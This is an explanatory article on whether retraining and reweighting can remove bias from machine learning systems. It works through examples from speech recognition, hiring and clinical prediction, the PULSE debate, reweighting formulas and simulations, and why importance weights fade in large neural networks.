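# Whether retraining or reweighting can remove bias from AI systems

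## What bias means here, and the dispute over whether data can fix it

Algorithmic bias broadly means that a computer system works worse for some groups of people than for others, or treats them differently in ways that people object to. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) defines it to include inaccurate results as well as discriminatory and unjust ones, as long as they vary with attributes such as race or gender. A speech recogniser is biased if it mishears Vietnamese speakers of English far more often than Americans, and so is hospital software that rates Black patients as healthier than they are. Most such systems learn from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer, so an obvious remedy is to change the examples, or how much each one counts, and train again. How well that works depends a lot on what caused the bias.

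### How a model learns, and what each correction changes

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, sometimes many billions of them. To train a speech recogniser, developers collect recordings and transcripts typed by people. Each recording is an input, and its transcript is the label, the answer the model should give. The model produces its own transcript, a formula called the loss function scores how far it is from the label, and the training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the score. After enough of these steps, the model can transcribe new recordings that resemble the ones in the training set.

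Retraining means training a model again, wholly or in part, on changed data or with a changed objective. In fine-tuning, a variant that takes less computation, developers continue training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few hundred hours of Nigerian English speech. Reweighting leaves the examples and labels unchanged but makes some examples count more in training. If recordings from a small group have a weight of ten, a mistake on one of them counts as much as ten mistakes on recordings with a weight of one.

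Ordinary training, known technically as empirical risk minimisation, lowers the average loss over all examples, counting each one equally. That average can be low even when the error rate for a small group is high. Suppose 95 percent of a speech recogniser's users speak with the accent that dominates its training data, and it gets 5 percent of their words wrong. For the other 5 percent of users, it gets 30 percent wrong. If everyone talks the same amount, the average error is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 30, or 6.25 percent, which would seem decent to a developer who looked only at that figure.

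Ordinary training adjusts the model to lower this same average. Cutting the majority's error by one point, from 5 to 4, lowers the average by 0.95 points. The minority's error would have to fall by 19 points, from 30 to 11, to lower it as much. So when reducing one group's error raises the other's, ordinary training will favor a one-point improvement for the majority over an 18-point improvement for the minority.

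A low share of the data harms a group when the groups differ in what the model has to learn, such as which sounds go with which words, and the model lacks the data or capacity to learn both patterns well. If the same parameters suited both accents, there would be no trade-off between them, and a low share would do little harm once there were enough recordings to learn from.

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) call the result "representation disparity" and examine what happens to it when a company keeps retraining on data from its own users. People whom a product serves badly tend to stop using it and supply no more data. Their group's share of the next training set drops, and the next model serves those who stayed even worse. In one of the simulations, two groups begin with equal numbers and similarly high accuracy.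 One group then has slightly fewer samples by chance, each retraining favours the other a little more, and after 500 rounds almost no data from the smaller group remains.

In a second example from Hashimoto and colleagues, half the users want the answer −1 and half want +1, and the system must give everyone the same number. The loss is the squared distance from what each user wanted, so an answer of zero treats both groups equally. But if users are more likely to quit when their loss is higher (in the worked case, a fraction e^(−loss) of them stays each round), this balance is unstable. Any small surplus on one side pulls the answer that way, which drives out people on the other side, and the only other equilibria are answers that suit one group alone. Retraining can therefore create an error gap where there was none. They propose training against the worst plausible mix of users instead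 of the actual one, and their method requires no record of who belongs to which group.

### Biased against what standard?

Some of the confusion in this subject comes from the word "bias". Statisticians call an estimate biased if it consistently misses the true value in one direction, like a bathroom scale that reads a kilogram heavy. In ordinary speech, bias means prejudice. AI Myths' *AI can be objective/unbiased*, a guide to common misconceptions, quotes the philosophers David Danks and Alex John London, who cover both meanings by defining bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind.

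A model can have one kind of bias without the other. Take a country where nine in ten nurses are women, and a model that puts the chance of an unnamed nurse being a woman at 90 percent. The model has no statistical bias, but a hospital that used it to screen job applicants would be discriminating against men. Conversely, a model reweighted as though a small group were ten times its real size no longer fits the population its data came from. Someone has introduced that statistical bias on purpose, to serve a social standard. Danks and London make the same point about such deliberate corrections.

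A request to remove the bias is therefore incomplete until someone names the standard, and standards differ in how much agreement they command.

The easiest kind of bias to agree on is an *error gap*, a difference in error rates between groups on a task where people agree on the right answer. Speech recognition is a clear example, since nobody disputes what the speaker said. Its accuracy is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of words wrongly substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) compares models dating from October 2021 to November 2025 and finds little evidence that the gap between mainstream US English and minority accents is shrinking. On one set of recordings, even the model that performed best on Vietnamese-accented English had a word error rate 10 percentage points higher for that accent than for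 the mainstream one. Further training does not close such gaps by itself. When *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) compared methods over 26 accent groups, ordinary fine-tuning lowered error rates but still performed poorly on several accents, and training aimed at fairness narrowed the differences further.

A *biased target* is a label or measured outcome that misstates what the system is meant to predict, and does so more for one group than for another. Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, describes a widely used American algorithm for finding the sickest patients so that hospitals could offer them extra help. Its designers measured sickness by health care spending, the most readily available number. But American society spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. An algorithm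 could therefore predict spending perfectly for everyone, with no error gap between groups when measured against the label, and still understate how ill the Black patients were.

A *contested value* is a question on which people disagree about what the unbiased answer would be. For example, readers may want different replies from a chatbot asked whether rich countries should admit more immigrants. One wants both cases at equal length, another wants to hear what most economists think, and a third would prefer the chatbot to decline to answer. A fourth objects that equal length is itself a slant because it makes the weaker case look stronger than it is. A developer can train a model towards any of these replies but has no agreed correct answer to check the result against.

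### Fixing algorithms and fixing people

In his *New York Times* article of 6 December 2019, Mullainathan, an economist at the University of Chicago, compares two studies he worked on, one that exposed bias in people and one that exposed it in software. In the first, published in 2004, he and Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, half of which carried distinctively Black names assigned at random. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks. The second was the study of the hospital algorithm.

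Detecting bias among the employers took months of scraping advertisements and faxing résumés, and the results showed bias on average without showing that any one firm was at fault. Detecting it in the algorithm was rote statistical work that involved feeding in patient data and comparing the outputs. The repairs differed even more. Mullainathan reads the evidence as showing that training people out of implicit bias has a modest effect at best. The researchers and the algorithm's manufacturer, by contrast, had each already built a corrected prototype, and many health systems accepted the researchers' offer of free help with replacing their algorithms. Mullainathan closes with a family photograph from his childhood in which the faces barely showed because the equipment was calibrated for white skin, and he writes that such a camera is much easier to fix than a photographer who fails to see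 dark-skinned people.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan, writing with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argue that algorithms can make trade-offs between competing values easier to see. Whoever builds an algorithm has to state exactly what it should predict and from what, while a hiring manager never has to write down the equivalent choices or trade-offs.

The claim is comparative and more guarded than its headline. It depends on what Mullainathan calls "proper regulation", which he says the United States lacked. Firms would have to store the data behind their algorithms, and a well-funded agency would have to employ people able to audit them. He also grants that better algorithms will not resolve the structural bias of American society. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, challenged the point about regulation. According to AI Myths, she replied that biased algorithms may be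 easier to fix in theory, but almost no researchers have access to them, let alone the people they affect.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, tweeted his approval, writing, "Bias in data can be fixed." His claim is narrower than Mullainathan's because it covers only bias in data, while Mullainathan's main example was a badly chosen target. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* reported the tweet that December alongside an opposing view from Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at University College Dublin. Birhane said that mathematics cannot solve the problem, since people need to think much more broadly about what bias is.

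Birhane and Cummins (2019), in *Algorithmic Injustices*, call technical fixes necessary but see limits to them. They argue that a fix can hide a bias without removing it, creating the illusion that the problem is solved. They cite a study of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words, in which "debiasing" hid gender associations that remained. They also object to treating categories as given. A hiring system needs a definition of a "successful" employee, and a policing system needs one of criminality. Both definitions simplify disputed ideas, and using them at scale helps to settle what counts as normal. Because societies' views of what is fair change, Birhane and Cummins think that no correction can be final. They would start from the people whom a system hurts most and ask why a pattern exists before using it to make predictions. For prisons, that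 means studying the history behind the crime figures before building a tool to forecast crime.

Birhane asked developers whether the tool is necessary in the first place, a question that leads to the case against some uses of AI altogether. In *Beyond Bias*, a talk given the same month in direct reply to Mullainathan, Barabas urged researchers to stop using "bias" as their anchor point. Axios labeled the two camps "bias-fixers" and "bias-blockers", but the labels fit poorly because one fixer wanted a new regulator and one critic thought the fixes necessary.

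### The blurred picture of Barack Obama

Six months later the argument resumed over a single image. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian et al., 2020) had presented a program that turns a blurred face into a sharp one by searching for a realistic face that matches the blurred picture when shrunk. The program starts from a random point among the possible inputs to StyleGAN, Nvidia's generator of realistic faces, and has StyleGAN produce the face for that point. It shrinks that face to the size of the blurred picture, measures the mismatch, and moves the point to reduce it. It repeats this a hundred times, which takes about five seconds. The result is an invented person, because an enormous number of sharp faces shrink to the same few pixels and the program cannot recover the lost detail.

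In June 2020 someone put an easy-to-run version online. The next day a Twitter user gave it a pixelated photo of Barack Obama and got back an image of a white man. Pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also came out looking white, according to *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (The Verge, 2020).

LeCun wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." StyleGAN had been trained on photographs of mostly white people, and he said the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. In later tweets, which Andrey Kurenkov collected for The Gradient, an online magazine about AI research, LeCun argued that engineers some years earlier had designed by hand the features a system looked for, and could build prejudice into them. Modern networks take in raw pixels instead, and he said that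 choosing one standard architecture over another does not bias them towards people of a certain type. He concluded that data was the main source of bias, and that the most efficient fix was to equalise how often each category appears in training. He denied ever meaning that data was the only cause, and also listed the features, the architecture, the objective function and the way people deploy the system. But he maintained that data was the cause in the case of PULSE.

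Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and had helped document the failures of commercial face analysis on darker-skinned women, rejected the framing. "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias," she replied, and referred LeCun to a tutorial she had just given at a leading computer vision conference. Its central message, as quoted by VentureBeat, was that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math", but also about society. Gebru asked the field to look at how pervasively people use its technology to marginalise others, a problem that balancing a photograph collection would not address. Much of the Twitter discussion that followed concerned LeCun's manner towards a Black woman who was an expert in the subject, and Gebru soon left the conversation.

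Other researchers disputed the claim on technical grounds. El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that a system trained on the whole American population would still make almost everyone look white if its loss function was the average squared error. The mathematics in the PULSE paper helps explain why. When many sharp faces fit one blurred input, the answer that minimises squared error is their weighted average, and a mostly white population makes that average look whiter. PULSE itself was designed to avoid this averaging, so El Mhamdi's argument weakens LeCun's general rule more than his diagnosis of the Obama picture. The Verge noted that data balanced to match the population of the United Kingdom would be mostly white, and a model trained on it would do better on white faces. LeCun's proposal to equalise the categories would avoid that, but one critic pointed out that equalising is also an algorithmic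 choice.

PULSE reports follow-up tests of several possible reasons its faces came out white. Varying the region of StyleGAN's inputs that the program searches had no effect, and starting the search from many random points did not help. Another test used 100 faces from each subgroup of a balanced dataset to check whether the search failed more often for people of colour. The search succeeded for 79.2 percent of Black faces, 83.4 percent of white ones and 90.2 percent of Latino or Hispanic ones, a pattern that cannot explain the white faces. The remaining possibility was StyleGAN itself, and the paper cites an analysis in which 72.6 percent of StyleGAN's generated faces were white and 10.1 percent Black.

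This favours LeCun's diagnosis, with two reservations. Menon and colleagues add that generators of this type can neglect the rarer kinds of image in their training data, which would make an existing skew worse. The artist Mario Klingemann also got more varied faces for Obama out of the same StyleGAN model by searching it differently. He showed only a handful of pictures, and Menon and colleagues gave no figures for their random starts, so his result and theirs are hard to compare.

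Deborah Raji, an AI accountability researcher, thought people looking for a cause were missing a simpler point, that nobody had noticed the problem before the public did. "People of color are not outliers," Raji told The Verge.

The most systematic reply to LeCun's position came the following spring from Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher. In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, Hooker (2021) disputes the belief that a model merely reflects its dataset. Hooker writes that a trained model can and does amplify the biases in its data if nothing is done to prevent it, and that some designs do more harm than others on the same data. LeCun's Senegal example changes the data while keeping the system fixed, whereas Hooker compares different models on the same data. Either change can alter who gets the errors, so showing that one works does not refute the other. The choice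 between them matters to Hooker for practical reasons, because resampling and reweighting take a lot of resources and require knowing in advance which sensitive features cause the trouble and having full labels for those features and all their proxies. *Bias in the Machine*, a later article on AI ethics, says that developers rarely meet these conditions. Hashimoto and colleagues had started from the same difficulty, since a company that runs a speech recogniser seldom asks its users where they grew up.

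## How reweighting works and who bears its cost

Hospital files and personnel records, unlike the logs of a speech recogniser, usually show which group each person belongs to. For data of this kind Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, proposed a weighting formula that has become a standard tool. AIF360, a software library for measuring and reducing bias, includes it. The weight of each training example depends on the person's group and on the recorded outcome:

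w = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

Each combination of group and outcome, such as "woman, hired", gets a weight equal to the share of the data it would make up if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the share it actually makes up. Combinations that are rarer than they would be if the two were unrelated get a weight above 1, and more common ones get a weight below 1.

Take 1,000 past applicants to a firm, 600 men and 400 women. The firm hired 300 of the men and 100 of the women, so the hiring rate was 50 percent for men, 25 percent for women and 40 percent overall. If sex and hiring were unrelated, hired women would make up 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, of all applicants. They make up 10 percent, so each of them gets a weight of 0.16 / 0.10, or 1.6.

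| | People | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 300 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 240 |
| Rejected men | 300 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 360 |
| Hired women | 100 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 160 |
| Rejected women | 300 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 240 |

The weights change no labels, but in the weighted data 240 of 600 men and 160 of 400 women count as hired, which is 40 percent of each group.

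The group totals have not changed either, with women having a total weight of 400 before and after. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes reweighting as giving underrepresented groups more importance, but the method changes only the balance between hired and rejected people within each group. If a badly served group has the same base rate (how common the outcome is within it) as everyone else, every weight is 1 and the formula does nothing for that group. Giving it more influence takes a different scheme, such as a flat weight of ten or group DRO, a training method that minimises the error of the worst-served group.

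### What the retrained model does

Among women, a hire now counts twice as much as a rejection (1.6 against 0.8), so the odds of being hired that the model learns for any given woman double. Among men, a hire counts two-thirds as much as a rejection, so the odds fall by a third. A woman with a 40 percent chance under the original model had odds of 2 to 3. These double to 4 to 3, a 57 percent chance. A man at 55 percent drops to 45 percent. If the firm interviews everyone above 50 percent, the woman now gets an interview and the man no longer does. On the original model's scale, the firm has in effect set a cut-off of 33 percent for women and 60 percent for men.

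Whether reweighting corrects a bias depends on why the firm hired fewer women. It undoes some of the damage if past managers turned down good candidates. But if the outcome were a disease that doctors had recorded accurately, reweighting in the same way would make the model miss men who are probably ill.

Reweighting is exactly equivalent to using two cut-offs, one for each sex, only if the model sees each applicant's sex and fits the data well. Kamiran and Calders would rather use sex only during training, because they think using it to make decisions contradicts the aim and risks legal trouble. The correction then relies on other columns that correlate with sex, such as occupation or hours worked, so some of it reaches the wrong people, helping men with typically female work histories and hurting women with typically male ones.

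Because of those same columns, deleting the sex column without any weighting may achieve nothing. Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. With the sex column, the share of men predicted to earn that much was 16.48 percentage points higher than the share of women. Without it, the gap was 16.65 points.

When that gap is zero, the predictions satisfy *demographic parity*, meaning that each group receives positive predictions at the same rate. The weights produce exact parity in the training data, but predictions for new people only approach it. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) used simulated loan applications to compare the weights with a method that imposes demographic parity as a constraint during training. When they trained on all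 the data at once, the constraint ranked first on fairness in all 16 scenarios, and the weights ranked second in nine.

Some learning programs cannot handle weights, so Kamiran and Calders also offer resampling, which builds a new training set with the weighted numbers from the table: 240 hired men, 360 rejected men, 160 hired women and 240 rejected women. Uniform sampling draws at random from each category, with repeats allowed. On average this has the same effect as weighting, but it discards some of the hired men, and the extra hired women are copies that add no information. Preferential sampling chooses borderline cases instead. A preliminary model ranks the applicants, and the program removes the hired men and rejected women closest to the boundary and duplicates the hired women and rejected men closest to it. A more intrusive option, which they call massaging, changes the labels. In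 the hiring example, switching 60 rejected women to "hired" and 60 hired men to "rejected" would equalise the rates.

On the census data, preferential sampling cut the decision tree's gap from 16.48 to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05 to 84.3 percent. Weighting and uniform sampling generally gave a worse trade-off between gap and accuracy than preferential sampling or massaging. Kamiran and Calders concede that accuracy is a debatable measure here, since it is based on agreement with labels that may be discriminatory.

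To find out which group the change comes from, Chen and colleagues tested eight methods, including reweighting, on 32 prediction tasks built from real data on income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and health care needs. Reweighting significantly lowered the privileged group's true positive rate, the share of deserving people who get the favourable prediction, in 20 tasks and raised it in none. It raised the unprivileged group's rate in 18 tasks and lowered it in none. Chen and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum. On average, the privileged group's rate fell from 70.4 to 64.6 percent and the unprivileged group's rose from 60.5 to 66.1 percent, leaving the privileged group slightly behind.

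### Six simulated populations

Many people would accept that exchange, since the group that lost ground had been ahead. But reweighting lowers predictions for whichever group has the higher base rate, and in medicine that can be a minority with more illness. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles measured what happens in that case, using simulated patients whose true condition was known.

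Each simulated population had 10,000 people in two groups, A and B. A formula turned three personal characteristics and group membership into a probability of having the condition, and a random draw determined who had it. Group B's base rate was always 10 percent. Group A made up either 20 or 50 percent of the population, and its base rate was 7, 10 or 13.5 percent, giving six combinations. Ionescu and colleagues trained each model on 70 percent of the people, with and without the weights, and tested it on the rest. They repeated this 3,000 times with six types of classifier: two versions of logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network. A person counted as a predicted case if the model's estimated probability was above 50 percent.

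The main measure was the false negative rate, the share of true cases that a model misses. Before any reweighting, this rate was lower for the group with the higher base rate. This is expected with a single cut-off, because belonging to that group raises a person's predicted risk, which makes true cases more likely to exceed the cut-off. To a developer checking for fairness, the model seems to underserve the other group.

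With logistic regression, when group A was a minority with the higher base rate, the repair raised group A's false negative rate from 30.7 to 36.8 percent, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Group B's rate fell from 41.0 to 38.9 percent. The gap between the groups shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, which would count as a success in a fairness report, but about 74 percent of that reduction came from the rise in group A's rate.

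Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for every classifier in every condition, which is possible because the groups differ in size. In a population of 10,000 where one person in five belongs to group A, about 16 more cases would be missed in group A and about 17 fewer in group B. The total number of missed cases hardly changes, but the additional misses fall on a group a quarter the size of group B. Group A's rate of positive predictions dropped from 12.6 to 11.1 percent, or 154 fewer per 10,000 members, of which 82 were true cases and 72 were false alarms. For a condition that is dangerous to miss and cheap to check, avoiding those 72 false alarms does not justify missing 82 more cases.

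The same weights can also do a lot of good, and someone who saw only the condition where group A was a minority with the lower base rate would recommend the method. In that condition, group A's false negative rate fell by 11.2 points while the majority's rose by 2.0, so only 15 percent of the narrowing of the gap came from the majority doing worse.

The pattern held across the classifiers. Reweighting raised the false negative rate by 3.9 to 6.2 points for a minority with the higher base rate, and by 1.4 to 2.3 points for a majority with the higher base rate. It made almost no difference where the base rates were equal. The oddest result came from the decision tree with group A as the higher-rate minority, where the gap was only 0.3 points before reweighting and 4.3 points, to group A's disadvantage, afterward.

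### Why small groups move most

The size of these changes follows from the formula. A logistic regression works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is 0 for an even chance and about −2.2 for a chance of 10 percent. For anyone in a given group, weighting multiplies the odds of the outcome by the weight on the group's positive examples divided by the weight on its negative ones. P(group and outcome) is the same as P(group) times the outcome's rate within the group, so P(group) cancels and the two weights simplify:

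weight on positives = overall rate / group's rate

weight on negatives = (1 − overall rate) / (1 − group's rate)

Dividing the upper expression by the lower one gives the overall odds divided by the group's own odds. In logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

shift = log-odds of the overall rate − log-odds of the group's rate

Every group therefore moves towards the overall rate, which is closest to the largest group's rate. If a minority of 20 percent has a base rate of 13.5 percent and a majority of 80 percent has a base rate of 10 percent, the overall rate is 10.7 percent. The majority shifts by only +0.08, while the minority shifts by −0.26.

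| Group with the higher base rate | Its share of the population | Its base rate, and the other group's | Shift in its log-odds | Rise in its false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, minority | 20% | 13.5%, 10% | −0.26 | 6.1 points | 82 |
| A, equal size | 50% | 13.5%, 10% | −0.16 | 3.6 points | 48 |
| B, equal size | 50% | 10%, 7% | −0.18 | 5.3 points | 53 |
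| B, majority | 80% | 10%, 7% | −0.07 | 2.0 points | 20 |

The harm depends only partly on the shift. In the equal-sized populations, group B lost more than group A from a similar shift because more of its true cases sat near the cut-off.

The derivation also explains why reweighting only halved the gap in positive predictions, from 4.1 to 2.1 points, when group A was the higher-rate minority. The simulation gave members of group A log-odds 0.7 higher than otherwise similar members of group B. Because risk varies widely within each group, averaging over its members shrinks the difference between the base rates to 0.34 in log-odds. The two shifts together remove 0.34, about half of the original 0.7.

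Strictly, the identity holds only for a large sample and a logistic regression that includes group membership and matches the process that generated the data. Ionescu and colleagues found a higher cost for a minority than for a majority in all six classifiers, so at least the ordering does not depend on that ideal case.

The simulation doesn't establish how large the effect would be in a real hospital. The simulated characteristics were unrelated to group membership, so the models could tell the groups apart only by the group column. Real characteristics such as income, address and medical history differ between groups, and many hospitals now leave race out of their models. Ionescu and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that fairness corrections affect groups less predictably in these conditions. They also tested only one cut-off and one division into two groups.

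People belong to several groups at once, so reducing one kind of bias can increase another. *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models* (2023) reports that weights based on neighbourhood deprivation reduced bias by deprivation but increased bias by race. Weights based on language created a gap where there had been none.

These simulations also don't model what happens after the prediction. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) argue that decisions change the population they act on, so a comparison on fixed data can make a policy look better or worse than it is. A policy that looks costly at first may lower costs later, and earlier studies found that some fairness corrections failed to help the disadvantaged group over time, or harmed it.

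There is some evidence from patients for the direction of the effect. In *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, a study from the same medical centre with several of the same authors, Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which of 19,430 women would screen positive for depression after giving birth. Women from racial and ethnic minorities were more likely than non-Hispanic White women to screen positive. The models' false negative rate was 18.4 percentage points lower for minority women than for White women without weights, but 1.8 points higher with them. White patients were among the least likely to screen positive, so the formula had given their positive results extra weight, and Wong and colleagues warn that this may perpetuate bias against everyone else. The models were weak predictors to begin with, which limits how much the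 exact figures can show.

### When the records undercount a group's cases

Everything so far about harm to the higher-rate group assumes that the records are accurate. Postpartum depression shows how the conclusion can reverse, because which group has the higher rate depends on the source.

*Racial Disparities in Postpartum Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a systematic review, cites a study of 655 women in which the odds of early depressive symptoms were 2.16 times as high for Black women as for White women. But in hospital discharge records, the odds of a recorded case were 0.31 times as high for Black women as for White women, according to *Assessing the Racial and Socioeconomic Disparities in Postpartum Depression* (2022). Black women are less likely to be screened and treated, and someone who never sees a clinician about her depression is not recorded as a case.

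The reweighting formula uses only the recorded rates. Suppose a minority makes up 20 percent of patients and has a true base rate of 15 percent, but doctors record only half of its cases. Its recorded rate is then 7.5 percent. If the majority's rate is 10 percent, accurately recorded, the overall recorded rate is 9.5 percent. Because the minority looks healthier in the records, reweighting raises its rate towards 9.5 percent, which helps but is still well short of 15 percent. With complete records, the same method would have lowered the minority's rate from 15 percent.

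The advice for a model trained on diagnoses is therefore the opposite of the advice for one trained on screening questionnaires. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) describes a study of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, in which reweighting narrowed the difference between Black and White women's risk scores more than leaving race out did. That favours reweighting if the difference came from missed diagnoses. Ionescu and colleagues note that even the corrected models in that study rated White women as being at higher risk, which suggests that the weights corrected only part of the undercount.

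A developer cannot tell from the false negative rate which situation applies. The rate is the share of *recorded* cases that the model misses, so an undiagnosed woman counts as healthy in both training and testing. To find out, the developer needs evidence from outside the dataset, such as a survey that screens everybody.

In *Preparing for the bedside*, Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024) faced this problem while preparing a postpartum depression model for use at an academic medical centre. In the centre's 2019 data, the recorded rate of postpartum depression among non-White patients was less than half that among White patients. The team suspected that the records reflected who had received treatment, and tried two kinds of weights, one based on a published rate of one in seven and the other on the recorded rates. With either kind, the model caught about 66 to 72 percent of recorded cases at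 the chosen cut-off, compared with 95 percent for the original model. The team chose a model retrained without race or weights, which caught 94 percent. They acknowledge that if non-White patients are underdiagnosed, this model could perpetuate the disparity.

Sometimes the recorded difference is real, but society chooses to disregard it. In Kamiran and Calders' example, male drivers had more accidents, but the European Court of Justice ruled in March 2011 that car insurers could no longer charge women less. A demographic-parity method suits that purpose because the law requires equal treatment whatever the base rates are. It doesn't suit the problem of missed diagnoses, because a sick patient gains nothing from her group having the same positive rate as a healthier one.

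### Setting a cut-off for each group

Weighting a well-fitted model amounts to giving each group its own cut-off, so a developer could skip the weights and choose the cut-offs directly. The developer trains the model once, without weights, to produce a probability for each person. The developer then uses data kept out of training to check what false negative rate each possible cut-off would give each group, and picks the ones that meet the goal. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed this method in 2016. Ionescu and colleagues suggest it for equalising error rates, although they did not test it.

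In their figures, the unweighted model's false negative rate was 30.7 percent for group A and 41.0 percent for group B. Lowering the cut-off for group B alone until its rate also reached 30.7 percent would close the gap without causing more missed cases in group A. In the population of 10,000, it would find about 80 more true cases in group B. It would also cause more false alarms there, but the figures do not include how many. Reweighting does not allow this choice, because the base rates and group sizes determine both shifts.

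Whether a developer can help one group without taking from the other depends on what a positive prediction leads to. If it leads to a leaflet or a follow-up call, more people can receive one. Kamiran and Calders had in mind banks and universities with a limited number of loans or places to offer, where each additional acceptance displaces someone. Chen and colleagues tested applying the newest of their eight methods to unprivileged groups only. Those groups kept their gains, the privileged groups lost nothing, and the overall rate of favourable predictions was on average only 0.01 higher than when the method was applied to everyone.

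A developer can also equalise error rates by making the better-served group worse off. One of the methods that Chen and colleagues tested adjusts a finished model's predictions until both false positive and false negative rates are similar across groups. It lowered the privileged group's true positive rate in 19 of the 32 tasks and raised the unprivileged group's in only 14. The developer still has to choose the level at which to equalise the rates, and when base rates differ between groups, equalising one measure of fairness will usually leave another unequal.

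The main objection to separate cut-offs is that they openly treat people differently according to their group. Kamiran and Calders found in 2011 that such cut-offs give a better trade-off between accuracy and parity than changing predictions at random, because they alter the least certain decisions first. They still rejected separate cut-offs as a practical solution, because decisions would depend explicitly on the attribute they are supposed to ignore. The objection is serious in hiring and lending, where the law may forbid such treatment. But it applies equally to a reweighted model that takes group membership as an input, as all the models in Ionescu and colleagues' simulations did. Those models also apply different standards to the two groups, which are harder to see because they are built into the parameters.

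## Why large neural networks can ignore the weights

The weights in those examples had an effect because the models were small. A logistic regression with a few columns of patient data cannot classify everyone correctly, so it has to accept some errors to avoid others, and the weights determine how much each error counts. A large neural network often has more parameters than training examples. With enough training, it can classify every training example correctly, including the rare ones, without having to make that tradeoff.

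Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Across runs, they varied the weight ratio between the two animals from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the ratio strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most ratios gave about the same result as no weights at all.

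The 17 differently weighted models also tended to agree on individual images, with 82 percent giving the same label on a typical test image. Networks trained with identical weights but different random starting points agreed 78 percent of the time. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote of nine runs for each weighting ratio before computing the 82 percent figure, which probably raised it, but the weights clearly had little effect.

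They also found that the weights' effect faded in BERT, a language model that they fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, BERT needed over 100 passes through the training data to settle. Developers usually fine-tune it for three or four, so they would stop while the weights still matter.

### The arithmetic of a fading weight

A linear classifier adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a parameter, to get a score, and the sign of the score is its answer. The *margin* of a training example is its score if the right answer is positive, and minus its score if the right answer is negative. A positive margin means the answer is right, and a larger one means the example is further from the boundary. With the exponential loss, an example costs e^(−margin), and a weight w multiplies that cost:

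w × e^(−margin) = e^(−(margin − log w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as subtracting log 256, about 5.5, from the margin. This subtraction matters less when the margins are large.

In the hospital simulations, even a small constant shift mattered because sick and healthy patients overlapped too much for the model to move them all away from the cut-off. But some datasets are *separable*, meaning that some boundary puts every training example on its correct side. Doubling every parameter then doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing the margins without limit. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the margins grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so the constant log w becomes an ever smaller fraction of them.

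Two training examples are enough to show how the effect of weights fades during training. A positive example is at +1 on a line, a negative one is at −1, and the score at position x is ax + b. Without weights, the boundary is at 0, halfway between them. A weight of 256 on the positive example pushes the boundary towards the negative one. If training starts from zero and takes very small steps, the margin at time t is log(1 + 512t) for the positive example and log(1 + 2t) for the negative one. Both margins keep growing, but their difference levels off at 5.5. The boundary therefore moves slowly back towards 0, from −0.47 at time 10 to −0.27 at time 1,000 and −0.16 at time one million.

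With more examples, the boundary tends towards the *max-margin* position, the one that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side. Because e^(−margin) falls so steeply, the nearest examples supply almost all of the push on the parameters, and only their location determines where the boundary ends up. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) showed that weights don't change this final position and that the remaining distance to it shrinks in proportion to 1/log t. It also showed that weights permanently affect the boundary when the examples overlap and no boundary can separate them, as in the hospital data.

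These proofs concern linear models, and Soudry and colleagues note that a different training algorithm can converge to a different solution. Byrd and Lipton's networks were not linear, and the effect of the weights faded under a second algorithm too, so the proofs explain the experiments only by analogy.

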